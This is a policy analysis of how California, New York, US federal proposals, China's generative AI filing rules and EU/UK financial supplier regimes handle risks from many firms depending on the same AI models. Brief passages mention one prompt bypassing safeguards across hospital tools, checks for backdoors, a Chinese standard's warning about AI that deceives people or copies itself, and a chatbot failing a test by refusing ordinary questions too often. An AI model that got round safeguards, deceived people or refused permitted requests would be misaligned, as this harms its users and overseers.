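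| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million. However, a developer can commit several violations, and a public lawsuit over a safety failure might cost it more in lost customers than the penalty itself.

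California and New York will mostly know only what developers choose to tell them. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but neither statute gives the office that receives the summaries a right to test the models. California tries to compensate by protecting employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

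### One model and four kinds of failure

Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so both laws apply. Suppose also that a thousand hospitals use dictation tools and record systems built on the model.

The laws deal best with a model's dangerous abilities. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must explain how it assesses that ability and what safeguards it uses, and must publish a summary of its findings. If an attacker used the model to cause a disaster on the scale the laws describe, the developer must report it.

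The state laws deal less well with a shared weakness. Suppose one prompt gets past the safeguards in all the hospitals' tools. The developer's framework should cover safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and an attacker who could use that prompt to get weapons advice would create the kind of risk the legislators had in mind. But if a thief uses the prompt to copy patients' records and directs every step, the theft probably falls outside the definition because there is human oversight. A developer that finds the weakness before anyone exploits it does not have to report it.

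A **shared mistake** hardly counts under the definition. If a model garbles the same medical terms everywhere and 60 patients die, the deaths exceed the threshold of 50. But the model has not helped to make a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and a fatal error is not murder. The definition also leaves out negligent killing. If the patients died one at a time over several months, the developer could also argue that there was no single incident. A model that made a thousand lenders turn away the same applicants would fit the definition even less, because it would injure nobody.

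An **outage** is excluded for the same reason, even if patients die because their records are unavailable. It would count if attackers caused it by tampering with the model's weights and somebody was hurt. An attack that only overwhelmed the company's servers would not count.

The laws thus define harm by its severity and by how the model causes it. The definition is the same whether one hospital or a thousand depend on the model. The revenue threshold comes closest to measuring reach, since a company with more customers usually earns more, but it applies to the whole company rather than to a particular model.

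Nothing that SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires would let a state find out how many of its hospitals would stop working if a particular model failed. It would be unfair to call this an oversight, because the legislators set out to deal with catastrophes from the most advanced models, and other laws cover hospitals and lenders.

### The attempt to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs Congress to pass a law or a court to find that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

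Just over a week later, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports. The order did not stop New York or, later, Illinois. It may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

The usual argument for overriding state laws is that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The argument has some merit, since a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to New York and 15 days to report the same incident to California. But New York copied most of California's definitions, and a company that meets the shorter deadline will also meet the longer one. Both laws also allow the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, though Congress has not yet enacted one.

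In 2026 members of Congress repeatedly tried to combine federal AI rules with an override of state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft of the Great American AI Act released in June would have set up a voluntary federal testing programme and, for three years, blocked state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its override of state laws.

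In July the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. It called for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

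None of this became law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

### CAISI and the voluntary accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has the most experience of any federal body in testing models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Like its British counterpart, CAISI depends on the companies' cooperation and has no power over releases under these agreements.

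Bullock writes that the administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Until then, officials had dismissed concerns about national security and dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws. On 29 September the White House issued another executive order, on what it calls "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

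OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

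An auditor might find a fault that the company's staff missed or chose not to mention. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord gives the government no power to penalize a company that ignores the findings.

The government has more influence in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In June 2026 the government also issued an export-control order against two Anthropic models, which a later section discusses. A hospital can look up the duties and deadlines in SB 53, but it has no published rule for predicting when Washington might intervene against a model it relies on.

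### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking Congress to go much further. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He argued that only a law would make every company comply. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become before companies have proved their safeguards.

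Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He argued that audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs that a big company with a single family of models can absorb. He wrote that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are also building.

The arithmetic supports Sacks's objection if the rules apply to every company. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million. But a law can exempt the smaller company, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, so whether Amodei's plan would protect incumbents depends largely on its thresholds. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially downloadable ones that users can strip of their safeguards.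 A law written to cover those models would also bind the small companies that make them, which strengthens Sacks's objection in one respect.

There is some reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's motives. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to stop. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. But Hashim's objection is that the company wanted too little regulation, while Sacks's is that it wants too much. The plan Amodei published six weeks later is more open to Sacks's objection than to Hashim's.

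Sacks's argument also matters for dependence on a few models, although he did not make that connection. If compliance costs drove smaller developers out of business, more hospitals and banks would end up using the same models, and more of their failures would coincide. Keeping small developers in business reduces this risk only if their models are more than fine-tuned versions of a large company's model.

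### The three bills before Congress

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, three serious bills were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a notable change from the summer drafts.

The revised **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would test the models. Trahan is leading the bill. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, is not formally on the new one, but Trahan says they are still talking.

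Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which also relies on independent verifiers. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The **SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

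The bills differ most clearly over who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supported the original FRONTIER Act, argued that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would cope better, according to a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal that relied on private assessors, argued that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the work faster and more independently than an industry that does not exist yet. It also warned that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Staffing is a problem for the SAFE AI Act too, because its evaluators would have to understand models as well as the developers do and would compete with those developers for staff.

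All three bills are mainly about dangerous models, so an ordinary mistake in a hospital's dictation tool is unlikely to get a model blocked. The SAFE AI Act might still help, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A patient might argue that a wrong word in a medical record is such an action, but the developer would presumably reply that the model only transcribed and that a doctor took the action.

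The SAFE AI Act would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. An order that stopped a model before release would harm no existing customers, but one that switched off a model already in use would itself cause an outage for every hospital using it over the internet.

Most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to come into force, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until the middle of 2028. Congress is not about to pass the draft, and bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

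## The Chinese approach: approval before public release

In China, a company normally has to assess a chatbot's safety and file it with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, whereas an American company can usually release a new model without asking the government first. The Chinese rules have no threshold for compute or revenue, so they apply to small services as well as large ones. They deal mostly with the content a service might produce for the public, but they also cover dependence more fully than the American laws do.

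### Why the government wants to check first

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven departments issued jointly. Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. The government presents the two aims as compatible, and in the same document it restricts chatbots and promises public training data and better sharing of computing power. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reports that an official of the state planning agency repeated the principle at a press conference in November 2026, saying that safety should run through the development, use and governance of AI.

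Article 9 makes a company that offers generative AI responsible for its output as a producer of online content, much as a publisher is responsible for its articles. The company cannot read a chatbot's answers in advance, the way a publisher can read an article before printing it, so testing the chatbot before release is the nearest substitute, if one accepts the comparison. The Measures require this check only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", because these could influence what large numbers of people believe or do.

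### Who has to file

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Article 17 also requires providers of services that could shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not define such services. A chatbot open to everyone clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a tool that designs bathroom tiles does.

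The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train the country's most powerful model and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures. California, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

The exemption probably covers a hospital whose doctors dictate their notes to an AI tool, since the hospital does not offer the tool to the public. A thousand hospitals could rely on one model this way without appearing in the regulator's records. The model's provider would still have to file if it also ran a public chatbot on the model.

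### Filing and licensing

The filing under Article 17 is legally distinct from a licence, which Article 23 requires only where another law or regulation does. Article 17 does not explicitly require a company to file before launch or to wait for the regulator's reply.

In practice, companies do wait. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, in other countries nearly two years ago. According to the Chinese news item *国行版Apple智能完成备案，阿里千问成苹果AI落地关键* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), the regulator announced in July 2026 that it was one of seven on-phone services to have completed filing, with Alibaba's Qwen models as the key component. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) called this a key regulatory milestone after a "prolonged delay". The features were still unavailable in mainland China in October, when *Alibaba AI models cleared for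 use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported the models' clearance. Part of the delay may have been commercial or technical, but a company that only had to notify the regulator would have had less reason to wait.

The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also use "technical measures", such as blocking, against a foreign service that breaks Chinese law.

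Many products evidently do not comply. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Most of these products had presumably never completed the official procedures, since only a fraction of that number of services have ever done so.

### The testing standard

The Measures do not specify what a security assessment should contain. In February 2024, TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published requirements for it in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the document as setting the standard for the assessment under Article 17.

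Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which is formally voluntary. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble completing either.

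Both versions list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state, but also pornography, the promotion of violence, and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or harm to their health
- two failings that matter in sensitive settings such as medicine and finance: seriously inaccurate answers, and answers that are not badly wrong but do not help

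The company first checks a sample of the training data it plans to collect from each source, such as a website. It must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collecting the material, it checks again using the same limit, then filters everything that remains.

Next, the company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 that might provoke bad answers, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. The company must update the questions every month.

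The 2025 standard sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
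| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under TC260-003, the company can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible must sign the report.

### A chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose a company tests a new public chatbot. Its staff find problems in 62 of 1,000 answers and its software flags 71, so the chatbot passes both checks, with 93.8% and 92.9% of answers acceptable. It also refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions (97%). But it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 ordinary questions (8%), including a harmless one about the Qing dynasty.

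The company retrains the chatbot to answer more questions. It now refuses only 12 ordinary questions (4%), but it also refuses fewer forbidden ones, 281 (93.7%), so it fails again. After a third round of training, it refuses 287 forbidden questions and 13 ordinary ones, and passes.

Failing a requirement does not necessarily end the process. TC260-003 lets a company report that it does not meet a requirement if it explains why not and how it plans to comply. The regulator then decides whether the explanation and plan are good enough.

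The pass mark for answers combines all 31 risks, which makes the test poor at finding ordinary mistakes. If the company writes only the minimum number of questions on inaccurate and unhelpful answers, they make up 40 of its 2,000 questions. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. A chatbot that got every one wrong would lose two percentage points and could still pass. The standard sets no separate pass mark for accuracy, though the company must try to make its answers more accurate and must take suitable precautions if people will use the service for medical information.

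The test also does not measure dangerous abilities in the way the EU's Code of Practice requires. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to the risks that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to make malware or biological weapons. It did not say how to test for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

### Building on somebody else's model

TC260-003 also required a company that built its service on another firm's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. This gave the regulator some control over defects originating in the foundation model, even when it was dealing with a company further down the supply chain. The 2025 standard omits this requirement. The Interim Measures still require foundation models to come from "lawful sources", but it is unclear whether an unfiled model could qualify.

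An app that only calls a filed model, for example through an API, follows a lighter procedure, registering with the local branch of the internet regulator instead of completing a national filing. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), describes this procedure in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Once an app is online, it must prominently display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses.

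This makes a shared dependence easy to see. Someone comparing two Chinese apps can check whether both run on the same model, whereas a hospital in the EU has to ask its suppliers. But the rule helps least with tools that hospitals and banks use internally, because these may never go through either procedure.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and 435 apps had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). 国家网信办 reported 1,245 filings and 955 registrations as of 31 October 2026. Filings had risen by two-thirds in ten months, and registrations had more than doubled.

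The lighter procedure may encourage dependence, because it gives companies another reason to call an existing model instead of developing their own. The cost of training a model could explain the trend equally well. The 1,245 filings also represent fewer than 1,245 independent models. Apple Intelligence, for instance, has its own filing but relies on Alibaba's models.

The arrangement also creates a legal single point of failure. If 100 registered apps called a filed model and the authorities suspended it, all 100 would lose access at once. The Interim Measures do not require the authorities to give the apps' operators notice or time to find a replacement.

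Chinese rules do at least address outages. Article 13 requires providers to offer "safe, stable, and sustained services". The 2025 standard requires them to back up their models, data and tools and to have a plan for restoring service. An assessor checks that the backups exist. The earlier TC260-003 also required companies to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was secure, but the 2025 standard dropped that clause too.

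The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 by the committee behind TC260-003, warns that developers commonly adapt foundation models and that security flaws in those models can pass to the models built on them. The Stanford researchers made essentially the same argument in 2021. The framework is guidance and imposes no legal duties. The 2025 standard addresses a small part of this concern by requiring providers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger.

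None of these requirements becomes much stricter as a model gains users. A chatbot with 100 users must meet the same pass marks as one with 100 million. The larger service needs more staff to monitor it, but the standard does not treat its number of users as a risk in itself.

### Political censorship and downloadable models

Critics see the system largely as an extension of censorship. Georgetown's CSET introduced its translation of a draft of the 2025 standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, by observing that the draft focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

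The required numbers partly support this. Of the 1,130 test questions that the standard assigns to particular risks, at least 400 concern content that violates socialist core values, and slightly more, 450, concern discrimination. But the company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, with a minimum of 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions that a model should refuse also need to cover only these two groups. A company could work hard to pass and still learn little about whether its model makes mistakes in medical notes.

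The standard includes a safeguard against excessive censorship, a set of questions that a model must not refuse to answer. This safeguard is limited because the company writes the questions and a bland official answer does not count as a refusal.

A second criticism concerns open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers. Over one year, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of downloads worldwide and American ones for 15.8%, according to research cited in the Chinese news report *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

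The Interim Measures regulate services to the public in mainland China, and publishing model weights for download probably does not count as such a service. A company in Brazil that builds a product on Qwen has no duty to file it in Beijing, and the Chinese regulator cannot make the company install a fix. If a model runs on a customer's phone, the 2025 standard requires the provider to have a way to send security patches and to remind users who have not updated. The standard contains no such requirement for published weights, although a defect in them could reach far more products.

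At the November press conference, the planning agency's official said that China would continue to encourage the open development of AI, 凤凰网 reported. Some Chinese legal scholars have made similar arguments. In 2023, Zhou Hui and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law that would require licences only for activities on a "negative list" and simple filing for the rest. Later versions would reduce the liability of developers who publish free open-source models. Reducing liability addresses the worry that regulation might discourage sharing, but it doesn't settle who should repair the copies.

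CSET questioned whether the authorities could enforce the final standard's stricter rules, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they replace their models. Providers must reassess a model after every important update, so frequent updates could mean almost continuous testing.

### Plans for a general AI law

China still has no national law devoted to AI, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网). An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not introduce a new approval procedure for models.

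The planning agency promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). 周 reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, gave more detail on 3 November. Wang said China would accelerate a "basic and comprehensive" law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. The government would periodically review the rules and revise those that no longer fit. Companies would get transition periods and could try out new products in regulatory sandboxes, where the authorities supervise them but allow more room for error.

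Life-cycle standards could extend regulation to stages that the Interim Measures mostly do not cover, such as a laboratory's internal use of an unreleased model. Whether they do will depend on how the government words the research exemption.

Wang also said the government would encourage developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. At present, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to report illegal content and illegal use. If a model put the wrong drug names into patients' records, the error might involve neither, so the provider could fix the fault without telling the regulator or the other companies whose products used the model.

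## Rules for critical suppliers as an alternative

The rules described so far depend on what an AI system is or does, such as how much compute was used to train it, what content it might generate for the public, or whether it screens job applicants. Financial supervisors mostly ignore such differences. If a bank cannot operate without an outside supplier, that supplier's failure can stop the bank, whether the supplier sells AI, data storage or payroll software. On this view, authorities should supervise the dependence itself. The EU and the UK already have laws that allow this.

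### The supervisors' argument

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the FSB asks supervisors to find out how badly a firm would suffer if an AI service failed, how many firms use the same supplier, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier with many customers poses little danger if they can all switch quickly, but its failure is dangerous if many firms need the service and cannot replace it.

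This test has no compute threshold. The AI Act puts the 405-billion-parameter model with 50 business customers in its upper tier, but not the 70-billion-parameter model with 5,000. A financial supervisor would probably look at the smaller model first if banks used it for something important.

The best figures come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms, which the FSB summarises. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their model providers, the top three accounted for 44% of the answers, up from 18%. For cloud providers, the top three accounted for about three-quarters. But the firms rated only 12% of their foundation model uses as highly material. Concentration was growing quickly while few firms relied on a model for anything vital, though that may well have changed since.

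Supervisors sound more worried now. In July 2026 the Bank of England saw "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from AI's effect on cyber and operational weaknesses, as AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports. In August Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the FSB, raised the matter with G20 finance ministers in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). The blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, quotes his call for firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey's most immediate concern was that attackers would use AI against suppliers that many banks share, a different danger from a bank's own model breaking down.

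The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, covers the banks' own use of models. It warns that suppliers "may change the underlying models powering their AI systems without adequate notice", much as the dictation company in the first section did. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the final version, published in October, also has 12 practices. The practices are options to choose from and are not binding.

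The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, told the FSB that practices for individual firms may not be enough to deal with concentration and correlated behaviour. The reason to supervise suppliers as well is that no bank can control what its competitors buy.

### What a bank must do under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It also covers any outside company that provides them with information and communication technology (ICT) services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A company that sells model access to a bank through an API fits that description.

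Article 28 of DORA requires a bank to keep a register of its ICT contracts. The register must identify those that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For these, the bank must also record the subcontractors that the service really depends on. If a fraud-checking tool runs on another company's model, the bank should therefore know whose model it is. The hospitals in the first section have no comparable duty.

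Under Article 29 of DORA, the bank must assess concentration risk before it signs a contract for a critical function. It has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical functions. DORA does not forbid such dependence, but the bank must weigh the alternatives.

The bank also needs an exit plan for each critical function. It must be able to leave the supplier without interrupting its business, and the contract must give it a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

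A register of contracts misses some dependencies, because a bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer. The FSB points out that pre-trained models often create dependence without a formal contract.

### A bank with one model behind two services

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt buys a customer-service chatbot from one company and a fraud-checking tool from another. Both products call the same model over the internet.

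The fraud tool supports a critical function, since the bank cannot safely process payments without checking them. The register therefore lists the tool's maker and, as a subcontractor, the model's provider. But the bank might reasonably classify the chatbot as non-critical, because its staff can answer the phones. It then only has to record its contract with the chatbot's maker, so the register does not show that both tools rely on the same model provider. To find this link, the bank has to go beyond DORA's minimum. The FSB recommends that banks keep an inventory of their AI and trace its supply chain.

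DORA requires a bank to set its own time limit for recovering each function and to be able to meet it, but does not set the number of hours itself. British banks do much the same with "impact tolerances", the longest disruption they consider tolerable for each important service.

The Frankfurt bank processes 20,000 payments an hour. The fraud tool normally holds back 2% of them, or 400, and staff can check up to 500. If the model fails, the bank switches to an old program that applies fixed rules and holds back 6%, or 1,200. The backlog then grows by 700 payments an hour. If the bank allows at most 2,800 payments to wait at once, it has four hours to restore the service or replace the model.

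The bank has less time than that, because the chatbot is down too. Customers with blocked payments phone the bank, which moves some of its fraud staff to answer them. If that cuts checks to 300 an hour, the backlog grows by 900 an hour and reaches the limit in just over three hours. The bank would miss this if it tested the two failures separately. DORA requires tests of critical systems and recovery plans at least once a year, and this bank should switch off both services in the same test.

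A bank cannot choose, connect and test a new model in three hours, so it needs a replacement ready in advance. The FSB accepts either a second AI supplier or a way to provide the service manually, which here would mean having more trained staff on call. If the exit is planned, for example because the provider is retiring the model, the bank has until the end of the contract's transition period, which might be several months.

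A second supplier protects the bank against an outage, but it may do little to catch the first model's mistakes. Suppose the bank tests both models on 10,000 known frauds and each misses 500, or 5%. If their mistakes were independent, the second model would miss about 25 of the 500 frauds that the first one missed. If it misses 400 of them, it is a poor check on the first, even though it would still catch 95% of frauds while the first was down.

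Supervisors know about this problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* from October 2025 record a workshop's warning that similar models, "even across different vendors", could produce correlated errors. The consortium's members do not speak for the Bank. A bank can run the comparison on its own past cases, which costs little and is more informative than counting suppliers. The next section examines how far different models share faults.

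### Which suppliers the authorities oversee

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They begin with the banks' registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains, so they may miss anything the registers leave out. They then consider how much harm a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

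The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. They provide cloud computing, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each company. It can demand information and inspect premises, but it cannot order changes, only recommend them. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in all. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the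 supplier. Such an order might cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent, so supervisors will presumably hesitate to issue one.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created Britain's regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designates the suppliers after consulting them and the financial regulators, which takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury designated none for three years. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms in October 2025. By April 2026 Meg Hillier, chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, was complaining that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Her committee wanted a commitment to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime that year, according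 to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

On 13 July 2026 the UK Treasury designated the British or European arms of the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Lewis Silkin expects further designations, but the Treasury has said it intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

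British regulators, unlike their EU counterparts, can make binding rules for these companies. A designated supplier must map what its most important services depend on, manage risks from its own suppliers, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report incidents to regulators and to the firms affected. It must also control the risks of changing a service and plan for an orderly end to it. Those last two duties would be especially useful for AI models, because the AI Act's Annex XII does not require a provider to warn customers before it changes a model or switches it off.

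Neither regime has designated a company because of its models, but both partly cover models through the companies that host them. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, British regulators can ask whether Microsoft has enough backup capacity and how it would cope if OpenAI withdrew the model. They can't order OpenAI to keep an old version available or to correct its mistakes. If the bank buys access directly from OpenAI, regulators may lose even this indirect control. Google is a special case because its cloud company sells access to models made within the same group.

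Regulators may be right to start with the companies that host the models. Many models run in the same few clouds, so one cloud failure can take down several of them at once, and a bank with two model providers may still depend on a single host. But a cloud can run without interruption while a model on it makes the same mistake at every bank that uses it. The supplier rules deal mainly with interruptions, so a regulator checking backups would have no particular reason to notice the mistake.

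### Hospitals and other sectors

The most obvious objection to these regimes is that they protect only finance. HM Treasury (2024) describes the British rules as targeted at services to the UK financial sector. Hospitals may benefit if a cloud company makes its whole business more reliable, but no authority has to assess how the company's failure would affect them.

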